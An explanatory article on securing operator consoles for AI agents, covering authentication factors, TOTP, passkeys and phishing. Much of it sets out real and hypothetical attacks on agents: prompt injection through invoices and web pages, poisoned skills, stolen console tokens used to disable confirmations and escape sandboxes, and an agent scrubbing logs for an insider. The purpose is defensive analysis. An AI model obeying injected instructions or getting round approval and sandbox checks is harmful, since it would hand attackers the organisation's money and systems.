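# Multi-factor authentication and credential handling for consoles that control AI agents

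## What is an operator console for AI agents, and why does access to it matter?

An operator console for AI agents is the web page, app or command-line tool, along with the interface behind it, that people use to configure, approve, watch and stop agents. Anyone who gets into it can change what the agents do, so organisations have to decide how people prove who they are before getting in, and how to protect the keys and passwords the console holds. Multi-factor authentication, which requires at least two different kinds of proof to log in, is the best-known answer to the first problem.

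An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and take actions through tools with little human intervention. The model is usually a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, and a tool is any other system the agent can use, such as a mailbox, a database or a bank's payment service. For example, a chatbot can draft an email to a supplier, while an agent can read the supplier's invoice, look up the order and pay. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also defines agents by their ability to decide and act with limited human supervision. Some agents also start other agents to handle parts of a task, as cyber security agencies from five countries note in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic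 AI services* (2026).

An operator is a person with authority to configure, approve, watch or stop agents. (Some AI companies instead use the word for a business that builds on their model.) Operator consoles take very different forms. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, has a control page in the browser. In Anthropic's *Define your agent*, the developer writes the agent's settings in a text file and applies them with a typed command. Microsoft puts the controls for an organisation's agents in the Microsoft 365 admin center, where administrators already manage ordinary apps.

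### Logging in, and what a login permits

A hypothetical wholesaler uses 40 agents to handle supplier invoices. Each agent checks incoming invoices against purchase orders and pays the ones that match. The agents, one of which is named billing-07, all share a configuration. Two operators, Dana and Luis, manage the agents through a single console, and either operator can approve a payment above $5,000, which is held until then.

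When Dana opens the console, it first has to authenticate her, which means establishing who she is. She presents credentials, which are anything that proves an identity or a right, such as a password, key, certificate or token. Proofs of identity fall into three kinds, called factors: something known (a password), something held (a phone or a hardware key) and a bodily trait (a fingerprint). A password plus the name of a first pet makes two credentials but only one factor, since Dana knows both. After she logs in, the console gives her browser a session token that stands in for the login, so she doesn't have to log in again at every click. Anyone who copies the token can usually act as Dana until it expires.

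Authorisation determines what Dana may do once she is inside. She and Luis may edit the agents' instructions. A bookkeeper at the same company may look up which invoices billing-07 has paid, but may not change anything. The console also keeps a log, a dated record of who did what.

Authentication and authorisation fail in different ways. If the bookkeeper can edit bank details but shouldn't be able to, the authorisation rules are wrong and no login method will help. If a stranger logs in as Dana, the system applies the rules correctly but gives the stranger Dana's access. Booth and colleagues also separate authentication from authorisation for agents, because billing-07 has to prove its identity to the bank and the ledger.

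### What a console can change

Seven kinds of setting matter most.

| Setting | What Dana and Luis use it for | What an intruder gains |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Telling the agents how to match invoices and when to pay | Agents that apply the intruder's rule to every invoice |
| Tools and permissions | Connecting the agents to email, the ledger and the bank | A route into systems that the intruder could not reach directly |
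| Stored secrets | Holding the keys that open those systems | Keys that may work outside the console too |
| Spending limits | Capping payments and computing costs | Bigger losses before anything halts, or computing at the company's expense |
| Approval rules | Deciding which actions wait for a person | Actions that wait for nobody |
| Logging | Choosing what the console records and for how long | Less evidence of the break-in |
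| Start and stop | Running, scheduling, pausing and retiring agents | An outage, or an agent that runs again after Luis has halted it |

OpenClaw's *Control UI (browser)* describes a single page where an operator can chat with the agent, edit its configuration file, install add-on skills, update their keys, change which commands need approval, schedule jobs, read the logs and stop a run. An intruder who changes nothing can still learn which tools and services the agent can reach. *Discover AI Agent Configuration*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, lists dashboards among the places where attackers find this information.

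Agents need keys for the services they use, and people often leave these keys in poorly protected configuration files for convenience, according to MITRE's *Credentials from AI Agent Configuration*. An intruder who copies the wholesaler's bank key can keep using it after being shut out of the console, until someone replaces the key.

An approval rule can be a single word in a file. Anthropic offers the policies "always_allow", which lets the agent use a tool without asking, and "always_ask", which requires a person to confirm first. The default for the standard set of tools is "always_allow", so a company that never changed it would have no approval step for an intruder to remove. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that designers or operators, never the agent, decide when an action needs human approval. This is sensible, but it also gives attackers a reason to steal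 the operator's account.

An insider can use an agent to alter logs without changing the logging settings. In a hypothetical scenario from the same agencies, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies advise giving agents no write access to logs.

The stop control does not always halt an agent's work immediately. When an operator archives an agent in Anthropic's service, no new session can use it, but sessions already under way continue. Deleting an agent in Microsoft's admin center is irreversible and also deletes its files, which is a reason to worry about who can do it.

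### One altered sentence

Suppose an intruder gets hold of Dana's session at six in the evening. The intruder opens the shared configuration and adds one sentence telling the agents to use any new bank details that an invoice gives for a supplier. The console saves the change, the intruder logs out, and each of the 40 agents loads the new text when it starts its next batch.

Neither logging out nor resetting Dana's password removes the sentence. If each of the 40 agents handles 20 invoices an hour, together they will have handled 11,200 by the time Luis starts work at eight the next morning. Most of those payments will be correct, since most invoices will have the same bank details as before. The incorrect ones will appear in the log as billing-07 or another agent paying an invoice that matched an order.

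MITRE's *Modify AI Agent Configuration* lists changing an agent's configuration as an attack technique, and considers it a concern because the change outlives any single agent and affects every agent that shares the configuration. In Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*, sharing is the normal way to work, because the developer creates an agent once and refers to it by an identifier in each session. Sessions can also run on a schedule with nobody present.

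The same design provides a remedy, because each update gets a new version number. Anthropic suggests using these numbers to tie sessions to a chosen version and to go back to an earlier one. If the wholesaler had tied its agents to a version that Luis had reviewed, they would not have used the new sentence unless the intruder could also change which version they ran. Without that precaution, the sentence stays in force until somebody reads the version history.

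Two incidents illustrate how far one edit can reach, though neither involved a stolen operator login. In the first, early on 14 May 2025, someone changed the standing instructions of Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X. Grok began to raise South African race relations in answers to unrelated questions. xAI called the change unauthorised and admitted that it had bypassed the company's review of such edits, in a statement reprinted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. The remedies xAI promised suggest that an employee made the change, not an outsider. Users noticed almost at once because the replies were so odd and so public, whereas a sentence about bank details would attract less attention.

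The other case is closer to a quiet change. In February 2026 the security firm CodeWall set its own AI agent to attack Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consultancy McKinsey. According to Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026), the agent gained the ability to rewrite 95 system prompts, the standing instructions that shape Lilli's answers. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that 43,000 consultants rely on Lilli. This was a test, and McKinsey reported no evidence that anyone besides the tester had reached client data. The test showed that the prompts could be changed, but not how long the consultants would have taken to notice a false one.

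### The argument for strong authentication

Set out in steps, the case runs as follows.

1. One login to the console reaches every agent that shares its settings.
2. Agents act faster than people can check them.
3. A changed setting stays in force after the intruder has left.
4. The agents carry out the change under identities that other systems trust, so the records look normal.
5. Strong authentication keeps out many of the intruders who would otherwise get in.

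Therefore the console needs a stronger login than an account whose misuse would be small, slow or easy to notice.

The first and third premises follow from how the products work. For the second, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents can act faster than people can monitor them, so that malicious behaviour goes unseen. They offer no measurements, but the wholesaler's example supports the premise, because two people cannot read 800 invoices an hour.

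The fourth premise needs a qualification. The agencies illustrate it with a hypothetical procurement agent that has wide access to finance systems and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it changes contracts and approves payments. The audit log looks legitimate because a trusted agent took every action. In a console break-in, though, there should also be a record of the edit to the agent's instructions, such as an entry showing that Dana changed them at six. The payments would still look normal, but anyone who asked Dana about the edit would learn that she did not make it.

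The fifth premise is easy to leave out: strong authentication protects a console only if every way in requires it. Lilli shows why this matters. CodeWall's agent had no credentials, but it found 22 interfaces that required no login and exploited a well-known kind of database flaw. Two-factor authentication on Lilli's front page would have made no difference.

### Is this not true of any administrator account?

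An operator console for AI agents carries largely the same risks as other powerful administrative consoles. On 11 March 2026 attackers struck the US medical technology company Stryker. According to preliminary findings in ThaiCERT's *Stryker Hit by Cyberattack via Microsoft Systems*, they took over administrator accounts, created new ones and used Microsoft Intune, an ordinary console for managing company devices, to wipe a large number of machines in a short time. Investigators found no malware. The attackers had the same reach, speed and trusted identity that an agent console can provide, although no AI agents were involved. A week later the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2026), urged organisations to protect such consoles with phishing-resistant authentication (a login that a fake site cannot reuse) and to require a second administrator's approval for sensitive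 changes. Both measures would suit the wholesaler unchanged. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly call AI systems "fundamentally IT systems" that belong within existing security practice.

Persistence is not new either. An intruder in an ordinary mail system can leave behind a forwarding rule that runs for months.

Agents add to the risk mostly through the kind of setting an intruder can change. A command to wipe a device does one thing, which its victims notice, whereas an agent takes an instruction in plain language and applies it to cases that the instruction's author never saw. The intruder does not need to know the wholesaler's suppliers, ledger or payment software, because the agents already have access and will plan the steps. A reviewer who sees the sentence about bank details may well mistake it for company policy. The agencies also point out that identical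 prompts can lead to different actions, so a strange payment by billing-07 might be an intruder's work or just an error by the model.

If the argument holds for administrator accounts in general, they should all have strong authentication, including agent consoles. The objection therefore does not weaken the conclusion, though it does weaken any claim that agent consoles need a special kind of login. The part of the problem specific to agents calls for careful review of changes to their instructions by someone who did not write them.

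### Manipulating an agent without logging in

A stronger login does not prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into text that an agent will read. For example, an attacker could send the wholesaler an invoice with instructions in tiny print for the agent to pay a different account. The attacker doesn't need Dana's password or hardware key, because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the invoice as one run of text and may act on what the invoice says.

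An intruder in the console changes the configuration for all 40 agents, while a poisoned invoice starts with the one agent that opens it, say billing-07. The invoice attack may not end there, because an attacker can make lasting changes to an agent without a login. MITRE's *OpenClaw Investigation* (2026) covers control pages left open to the internet and, as a separate case, a web page built by researchers at the security firm HiddenLayer. An agent that read the page ran a script that planted lasting instructions in its future prompts. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* includes another method, in which an attacker gets an agent to store a false preference in its memory. NIST's draft lists its questions on prompt injection separately from those on authentication and authorisation.

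Still, the console's settings matter to both. If billing-07 obeys the tiny print, its permissions, payment cap and $5,000 approval rule determine how much money leaves the company. An intruder in the console can remove all three, and injected text sometimes can too. MITRE found that malicious text could disable security features within OpenClaw. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore advise that no agent should be able to modify its own privileges.

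## What happened when outsiders reached such consoles?

Security researchers carried out nearly all the publicly documented break-ins to systems that control AI agents, to demonstrate weaknesses. In the main cases from October 2025 to October 2026, nobody reported that the break-in started with a stolen operator password. Usually the outsider bypassed the login page or obtained something the system accepted instead of a login.

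### ServiceNow: an email address as proof of identity

ServiceNow sells a cloud platform on which large organisations run IT support and other internal services. Employees can use Slack or another outside program to ask its chatbot, Virtual Agent, to order a laptop or file a support ticket. In October 2025 Aaron Costello of the security firm AppOmni found that an outsider could use the same channel to run ServiceNow's AI agents as an administrator. AppOmni named the flaw BodySnatcher, and the public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-12420.

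ServiceNow used a fixed secret to verify which program had sent a message from outside. For the connections that served AI agents, it had shipped the same secret to every customer, so anyone who learned it could send messages to any customer with those connections active. To identify the user, ServiceNow relied on an email address. If a message gave the address of an existing account, ServiceNow treated the sender as the owner of that account. An attacker could therefore impersonate an administrator who logged in with a hardware key, because these messages bypassed the page that asked for the key.

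On their own, these two mistakes only let Costello write to a customer's support staff in an administrator's name, and the replies went elsewhere. The flaw became serious because the channel could also start AI agents, and ServiceNow supplied customers with an example agent that could create records anywhere in the database, including the list of users. Costello told this agent to create a new user and make it an administrator. He then reset the new account's password, logged in and had access to the whole platform.

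The agent asked the user to confirm before each change, but this did not stop Costello. He could not see the question, so he waited a few seconds and sent his agreement. This worked because the question was meant for the administrator, and ServiceNow was treating Costello as the administrator.

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it on 30 October by replacing the secret and removing the example agent. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), published on 12 January, ServiceNow could do this itself for the systems it hosts, but customers who run their own copies had to install an update. TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation* reported a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and no sign of exploitation. The lack of known victims is reassuring but not conclusive, because an attack before the fix would have run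 under a real administrator's name.

AppOmni argues that MFA would have stopped BodySnatcher if ServiceNow had required a second factor when it linked the outside user to an account. MFA at the login page would not have stopped the attack. Requiring everyone to use single sign-on, where one company login opens many systems, would not have been enough either, because the attacker could have told the agent to enable another login method or create an interface that needed no login.

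### OpenClaw: consoles on the open internet

ServiceNow could repair most of its customers' systems in a week, but OpenClaw runs on machines that its users set up themselves. It began as Clawdbot and was renamed Moltbot on 27 January 2026, then OpenClaw three days later. A program called the gateway connects its control page to the agent and to the owner's mail, chat and other services.

MITRE dates its first OpenClaw case, AML.CS0048, to 25 January 2026. The researcher Jamieson O'Reilly searched Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet, for the title of the control page and found hundreds of consoles. In those he could enter, he read configuration files that held plain-text keys for Anthropic's models, Telegram and Slack. He could also chat with the agents, one of which printed its standing instructions when he asked. He used an agent's skills to gain full control of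 the container, the isolated environment in which it ran.

O'Reilly's work was a demonstration, although these consoles belonged to real people. PromptRiskDB's *Exposed ClawdBot Control Interfaces Leads to Credential Access and Execution*, a copy of MITRE's record, classes the case as an exercise. It lists stealing private conversations and sending messages in the owner's name only as things he could have done.

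O'Reilly's search returned over 1,800 consoles, but only eight consoles had no login at all, according to HackingPassion, a security blog. Bitdefender, a security company, traces the problem to a common way of setting up remote access. OpenClaw automatically approved connections from the same computer because it assumed they came from the owner. Owners who wanted to reach their agent from elsewhere put a reverse proxy in front of it, which is a program that receives traffic from the internet and passes it on locally. The gateway then treated every visitor's connection as local and approved it.

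In 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, O'Reilly said that exposed administrative pages "are as old as the web itself". OpenClaw has since closed this route. According to its *Network exposure* page, the gateway now rejects traffic from a proxy on the same machine unless the owner has listed that proxy in the settings.

### How many consoles were exposed?

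Four security companies counted OpenClaw consoles within about two weeks and got very different totals. The counts appear in Modat's *Moltbot Unmasked* (2026); Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*; *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* by João Cruz, a researcher at Bitsight; and Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, which reports SecurityScorecard's figures.

| Company | Dates in 2026 | What it searched for | Result |
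|---|---|---|---|
| Modat | 26 to 28 January | Control pages reachable over the web | 635 |
| Censys | 31 January | The titles of web pages | 21,639 |
| Bitsight (Cruz) | 27 January to 8 February | Consoles on OpenClaw's usual port, once a day | More than 30,000 in total |
| SecurityScorecard | Published 9 February | Page icons, security certificates and domain names | 40,214 on 28,663 addresses |

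Much of the difference comes from growth. Censys saw the number rise from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week, so scans on 28 January and 31 January covered different populations.

The methods differed too. Censys searched for page titles containing Clawdbot or Moltbot, which would miss consoles already renamed OpenClaw. Cruz checked only one port, the numbered channel on which OpenClaw normally accepts connections, while Modat found consoles on many others. Cruz's total also counts every distinct console seen over 13 days, even those their owners had taken down by the end. SecurityScorecard's two figures differ because several consoles can share an address.

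Later counts were even higher. In *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, SecurityScorecard explains that it usually sees exposure fall after a first scan as owners patch their systems, but here exposure rose with adoption. The company's count later passed 135,000. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying AI agents, cites checks from late March that found about 500,000 internet-facing installations. Just over 15,000 of these, or about 3%, were directly open to a known remote attack.

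None of these totals counts break-ins, or even unlocked consoles. Censys found that most of the consoles it could reach still required a token, a shared secret that worked much like a password, before a visitor could see or do anything. SecurityScorecard's estimates of the share of consoles that were vulnerable are hard to reconcile. Press reports gave 63%, the company's own later article gave 35.4%, and the 12,812 consoles it considered open to remote takeover make up 32% of the 40,214.

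A required token could also be too weak to protect the console. Cruz set up his own copy of OpenClaw and found that it accepted the single letter "a" as a token. Versions released before the software was named OpenClaw could run with no login. OpenClaw did have something close to a second factor, because it checked the identity of the browser's device and required the owner to approve new devices. But this check did not work over an unencrypted connection, and Cruz found that owners commonly got round the problem by turning the check off with one setting. The current version can also check devices over unencrypted connections. It refuses blank tokens, and its security audit warns about tokens shorter than 24 characters.

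Attackers were looking for exposed consoles. Cruz quotes someone who set up a decoy console and saw the first probes within minutes. The more capable attackers ignored the agent and tried to get past the gateway's login. SecurityScorecard linked 549 exposed consoles to earlier breach activity. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) took this as a sign that some of the systems had already been compromised. That may be right, but the link does not show that anyone got in through OpenClaw, because an attacker may have broken into the server before its owner installed the agent.

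### Did the default settings expose the console?

SecurityScorecard blamed OpenClaw's defaults. According to SiliconANGLE's account of its report, OpenClaw accepted connections from every network "out of the box" unless the owner restricted it. But OpenClaw and Censys both say that only the owner's computer can connect by default.

The disagreement comes from two ways of installing the same software. On an ordinary computer, OpenClaw by default accepts connections only from that computer. In a container, a packaged environment that many people use on rented servers, it listens on all network interfaces, because otherwise nothing outside the container could reach it. OpenClaw's *Security* acknowledges that container images are exposed by default and advises owners to require a login. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis* (2026), a review of the code of one February version, found the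 same two defaults. The local default predates the bad publicity, since OpenClaw Lab's *Gateway security* already describes it for Moltbot.

So SecurityScorecard's claim is wrong for an ordinary installation and largely right for a container. Even in a container, the reviewed version would not start on a wider network without a token or password, so the default normally exposed a login. The review may not apply to most of the consoles in SecurityScorecard's scan, because 78% carried one of the two older names and those versions may have been more permissive.

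Many owners also chose to expose their consoles. Owners choose where the gateway listens during setup, and Cruz describes people renting a cheap server and opening the console to the internet because they wanted their assistant available anywhere. Safer defaults help less when they prevent people from doing what they installed the product to do.

### OpenClaw: one click and a stolen token

The flaw CVE-2026-25253 affected even owners who kept their console off the internet. Suppose Dana runs OpenClaw on her laptop and allows connections only from the laptop itself. Her browser stores the console's token so she does not have to enter it each time.

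The control page could take the gateway's address from the link that opened the page. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), the page did not check this address. It connected as soon as it loaded and sent the stored token. An attacker only had to get Dana to click a link that named the attacker's server. She would not have to type a password or approve anything.

Dana's local-only setting blocks incoming connections from other computers, but it doesn't block her browser's outgoing connections, which is how the token reached the attacker. Because the browser runs on the same laptop as the gateway, a malicious web page open in it could also pass the attacker's commands to the gateway. The protection relied on everything on Dana's machine acting for her.

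With the token, the attacker could change the agent's configuration. MITRE describes the attacker turning off the agent's confirmation requests, moving the agent's commands out of the sandbox that separates them from the rest of the computer, and then running any commands they like. The whole attack took milliseconds. In the wholesaler example, the attacker would have removed the $5,000 approval rule before Dana finished reading the page.

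Researchers at the security firm DepthFirst found the flaw in late January 2026, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*. Version 2026.1.29 fixed it, and the details became public in the first days of February. The documented case is a demonstration, but owners of older versions remained at risk, and code for exploiting the flaw was public by 9 February. The 78% of consoles in SecurityScorecard's scan that had older names were running versions from before the fix.

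A stronger login would not have helped Dana, because the attacker stole the token that the console accepted after she was set up. A later section covers stolen sessions in general and OpenClaw flaws that gave an attacker lasting access.

### Attacks that went around OpenClaw's console

The other two cases in MITRE's investigation did not involve the console's login. One is HiddenLayer's web page with hidden instructions. In the other, dated 26 January, O'Reilly published a poisoned skill, an add-on that teaches the agent a new task, on the sharing site ClawdHub. When people used it, it displayed a harmless message saying they had been hacked. MITRE reports over 4,000 downloads within an hour, but O'Reilly told 404 Media that he had used a script to inflate the count and make the skill look popular. He could easily fake the skill's reputation this way, and the count does not show how many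 machines he reached.

Access-control faults are the largest group of OpenClaw's reported weaknesses. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) puts their share at 35.3%, though the category also includes agents that exceed their permissions without any intruder. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories between 31 January and 15 April. It explains that the gateway matters more than other parts because whoever controls it gains access to every component it connects.

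### Rewriting the instructions on other platforms

An intruder does not need the console if the agent's instructions are stored somewhere less protected. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* reports that the system prompts for McKinsey's Lilli platform were in the same database as its ordinary data. CodeWall's agent could therefore reach them without a second break-in.

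Commentators dispute how much CodeWall proved. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform* (2026), an outside commentary, considers the flaw credible but the full extent of the damage unproven. Michael D'Angelo, in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, also notes that CodeWall did not publish the exact requests it used. McKinsey confirmed that there were problems and that it fixed them within hours. The weakness is therefore well supported, but the figure of 46.5 million readable chat messages, which Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* repeats, depends mainly on CodeWall's word. Public accounts do not report that anyone changed the prompts.

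Two cases followed in July. *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that researchers needed only one edit permission to create a rogue agent in Google's agent platform, and that one compromised agent could take over every other agent in the same project. At the wholesaler, this would mean that a bookkeeper allowed to edit one minor agent could take control of all 40. The fault would lie in the permissions given to her genuine login.

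The second July case concerned ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder. A single phishing link could lead to the creation of malicious agents, according to *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026). If Luis compared the instructions of all 40 agents with the versions he approved, he would catch altered instructions but not an extra agent that an intruder had created.

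In October 2026, researchers at Zenity Labs showed how prompt injection could spread from one agent to a whole platform. They attacked Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, on which companies run their agents, using a chain of flaws they called AgentCorruption. ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026) describes how they manipulated one publicly accessible agent into giving up its temporary credentials, without needing an operator's login. By default, those credentials let them read, change and delete all the other agents in the same account and region. They could also alter the agents' long-term memory, which would keep influencing the agents after the attack.

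### Which attacks would MFA at the login page have stopped?

MFA at the login page would clearly have helped in only one of the nine situations below, where a weak token was all that protected the console. This doesn't make MFA a poor defence, because researchers publish the software flaws they find, while criminals who log in with stolen passwords have no reason to report it. The attackers at Stryker took over administrator accounts, and the same could happen to an agent console without any unusual flaw for a researcher to report.

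| Case | What failed | What an intruder could change | What is documented | Would MFA at the login page have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow, October 2025 | One secret for all customers; an email address as proof of identity | Almost anything, as an administrator | Demonstration; no known exploitation | No, but MFA at account linking would have |
| OpenClaw consoles without a login, January 2026 | The gateway treated internet visitors as local | The agent's settings and actions | Demonstration on real users' consoles | No, because these visitors skipped the login |
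| OpenClaw consoles with a weak token, early 2026 | Tokens short enough to guess | The agent's settings and actions | Probes of a decoy console | Yes, if every route required it |
| OpenClaw poisoned skill, January 2026 | Users installed an add-on they had not checked | Whatever the agent could reach | Demonstration with a harmless message | No |
| OpenClaw stolen token, early 2026 | The control page sent its token to an unchecked address | Confirmations, the sandbox and the computer itself | Demonstration | No, because the token already gave access |
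| McKinsey's Lilli, February 2026 | Interfaces without a login; a database flaw | 95 system prompts | Test by a security firm; extent disputed | No |
| Google's agent platform, July 2026 | One edit permission reached too far | Other agents in the project | Demonstration | Only if the attacker had to steal a login to get the permission |
| ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder, July 2026 | A link could lead to the creation of agents | New agents under the intruder's control | Researchers' warning | Probably not, if the victim was already logged in |
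| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, October 2026 | Default permissions covered other agents | Other agents and their memory | Demonstration | No, because the attack began with a public agent |

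## Which login methods stop which attacks, and how well?

Almost any second factor stops an attacker who has only an operator's password. Passkeys and security keys also stop relay phishing, which texted codes, app codes and push prompts do not. In relay phishing, a fake login page forwards everything the victim types to the real one as it happens. This matters for an operator console because an attacker who wants control of 40 agents has good reason to target an operator such as Dana or Luis instead of trying leaked passwords on thousands of strangers.

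### Passwords and texted codes

When a user chooses a password, the console should store only a hash of it, a scrambled value that is hard to turn back into the password. At each login, the console hashes what the user types and compares the result with the stored hash. An attacker can still guess the password, try one that leaked from another site where the user had the same password, or trick the user into typing it on a fake page.

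NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US government's technical standard for logging in, requires at least 15 characters for a password used alone and eight for one used with a second factor. The console must check new passwords against a list of common and leaked ones, and it must not use security questions, such as the name of a first pet. It must not make people change their passwords on a schedule, but it must force a change after evidence of a compromise. These rules make passwords harder to guess, but even a 30-character password gives no protection once a user types it into a fake login page.

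With a texted code, the console sends a random number, usually six digits long, to Dana's phone, and she types it in to log in. This stops an attacker who found her password in an old leak. But the code only proves that someone received the text, and attackers sometimes get a phone company to move a victim's number to another SIM card. Codes sent over the telephone network are the only login method that NIST labels "restricted". An organisation that uses them has to offer an alternative, tell people about the risk and plan for when NIST stops accepting them. Emailed codes do not count as a second factor, partly because a password alone may open the mailbox.

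### How an app produces six digits

An authenticator app needs no message from the console, because Dana's phone and the console calculate the same code separately. *TOTP* (M'Raihi, Machani and colleagues, 2011) describes the usual method, the time-based one-time password.

1. At setup, the console creates a random secret and shares it with the app, usually through a QR code that Dana scans. Both keep a copy.
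2. When Dana needs a code, the app counts the complete 30-second periods since the start of 1970. At second 59 the count is 1, and at second 60 it becomes 2.
3. The app feeds the secret and the count into a one-way function called HMAC-SHA-1, which returns 20 bytes. A byte is a number from 0 to 255.
4. The app picks four neighbouring bytes out of the 20. The last byte determines where the four begin.
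5. The app reads those four bytes, without their first bit, as one large number and keeps the last six digits.

As a formula:

T = floor(seconds since 1970 / 30)

code = Truncate(HMAC-SHA-1(secret, T)) mod 1,000,000

"Truncate" selects four bytes, and "mod 1,000,000" keeps the last six digits. The last two steps come from an older method that uses a counter instead of a clock. In a worked example from *HOTP* (M'Raihi, Bellare and colleagues, 2005), the last of the 20 bytes points to position 10. The four bytes that start there make the number 1,357,872,921, so the code is 872921.

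The console repeats the calculation with its own copy of the secret and its own clock, and accepts the code if it matches the result. Because typing takes time, the console may also accept the code from the previous period, so a code can work for up to a minute. It must not accept the same code twice.

An attacker is unlikely to guess a six-digit code. The chance of success is roughly the number of codes the console accepts at any moment, times the number of attempts, divided by the million possible codes. If the console accepts two codes and cuts the attacker off after 100 wrong attempts, the highest limit NIST normally allows, the chance is 1 in 5,000.

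The method has two weaknesses. The console needs a usable copy of every secret, so an intruder who copies them can calculate everyone's codes. The formula also doesn't take the website into account, so the app shows 872921 whether Dana is looking at the real console or a copy of it.

### Push prompts, with and without a number

With a push prompt, Dana doesn't have to type a code. After she enters her password, she taps "yes" on her phone to confirm that she is trying to log in.

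An attacker who already has a user's password can repeatedly trigger login approval prompts until the user taps "yes" to make them stop. NIST calls this an authentication fatigue attack and, because of it, no longer accepts prompts that can be approved with a tap. This includes prompts that show a number to compare with the one on the login page, because people approve them without comparing.

With number matching, the login page shows a number that Dana has to type into her phone. If an attacker started the login, the number is on the attacker's screen, so Dana doesn't know what to type. Some versions let her pick the number from a short list instead. NIST does not consider this sufficient, since a tired person may tap a number at random and get it right. With three choices, a random tap would be right one time in three. NIST also recommends limiting how many prompts the system sends before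 the next successful login.

Number matching works against unexpected login prompts. It is much less effective when a user believes they are logging in, because the attacker can then show them the number.

### Passkeys and security keys

A passkey is a pair of linked cryptographic keys. The private key signs data, and the public key can check a signature but cannot create one. A security key is a small device that holds private keys and connects to a computer by USB or wirelessly. Phones and laptops can hold passkeys too. *Web Authentication* (2026), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard known as WebAuthn, defines how websites use passkeys.

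To log in with a security key, Dana first registers it with the console. The device creates a new pair of cryptographic keys for that site, keeps the private key and sends the public key to the console.

1. The console sends her browser a challenge, a random value made for this login. The standard's sample code uses 32 random bytes.
2. The browser adds the origin, which is the address of the site that the page really came from. It only offers passkeys that belong to that site.
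3. Dana touches the security key and enters a PIN or gives a fingerprint.
4. The security key signs data that covers both the challenge and the origin.
5. The console uses Dana's public key to check the signature. It also checks that the challenge is the one it just sent and that the origin is its own.

An attacker who records a signature cannot reuse it, because each login requires signing a new challenge. Stealing the console's list of public keys doesn't let an attacker log in either, because creating a signature requires the private key.

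The PIN protects the security key if someone steals it. The PIN never leaves the key, which must lock after at most ten wrong attempts under NIST's rules. A thief with ten guesses at a random four-digit PIN has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing it. A fingerprint can replace the PIN, but it never counts as a login by itself because it isn't secret, since people leave fingerprints on whatever they touch.

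### Dana and the fake console

Suppose the wholesaler's console is at agents.example and an attacker has built a copy at agents-login.example. The attacker texts Dana a link to the copy, with a warning that billing-07 has stopped paying suppliers. She is worried and in a hurry.

In the first version of the story, she uses an authenticator app.

1. Dana types her password on the fake page. The attacker's server enters it at the real console.
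2. The real console accepts the password and asks for a code, so the fake page asks for one too.
3. Dana reads 872921 from her phone and types it in. The attacker's server submits it a second or two later, while it is still valid.
4. The real console has received the right password and the right code. It issues a session token to the attacker.
5. The fake page shows Dana an error and sends her to the real console, where she logs in normally and finds billing-07 working.

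The app and the console both did their calculations correctly. A texted code would have gone the same way.

In the second version, Dana uses a security key. The attacker again gets her password, and the real console sends the attacker's server a challenge. The fake page can pass this challenge to Dana's browser and ask for a signature, but the attack fails at this step. If the page requests the passkey for agents.example, the browser rejects the request because the page came from agents-login.example. If the page requests a passkey for its own address, the security key has none, because Dana never registered there. Even if a faulty browser returned a signature, it would contain the wrong origin, and the real console would reject it.

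Dana did not have to notice anything. Under NIST's definition, a phishing-resistant login must keep the proof from an impostor without relying on the user's vigilance. The login also displays no code that a caller could persuade her to read out.

NIST also accepts channel binding, which ties the proof to a specific encrypted connection. US government smart cards use it. Channel binding is slightly stronger because it works even if the attacker has a fraudulent certificate for the real site's name.

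The protection disappears if the console still accepts a weaker login method. The attacker only has to claim on the fake page that security keys are temporarily unavailable and ask for an app code. If Dana's account accepts a code as a backup, the attacker can log in with it, as in the first version of the story. So the wholesaler has to remove the weaker methods from operators' accounts as well as adding the stronger one.

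| Login method | Attacker has only the password | Attacker sends repeated prompts | Attacker relays the login through a fake page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password alone | Gets in | Does not apply | Gets in |
| Password and texted code | Stopped, unless the attacker has taken over the phone number | Does not apply | Gets in |
| Password and app code | Stopped | Does not apply | Gets in |
| Password and simple push prompt | Stopped if Dana rejects the prompt | Gets in if she taps "yes" once | Gets in |
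| Password and prompt with a number to type | Stopped | Stopped in most cases | Gets in |
| Passkey or security key, with no weaker backup | Stopped | Does not apply | Stopped |

### Fake AI advertising portals

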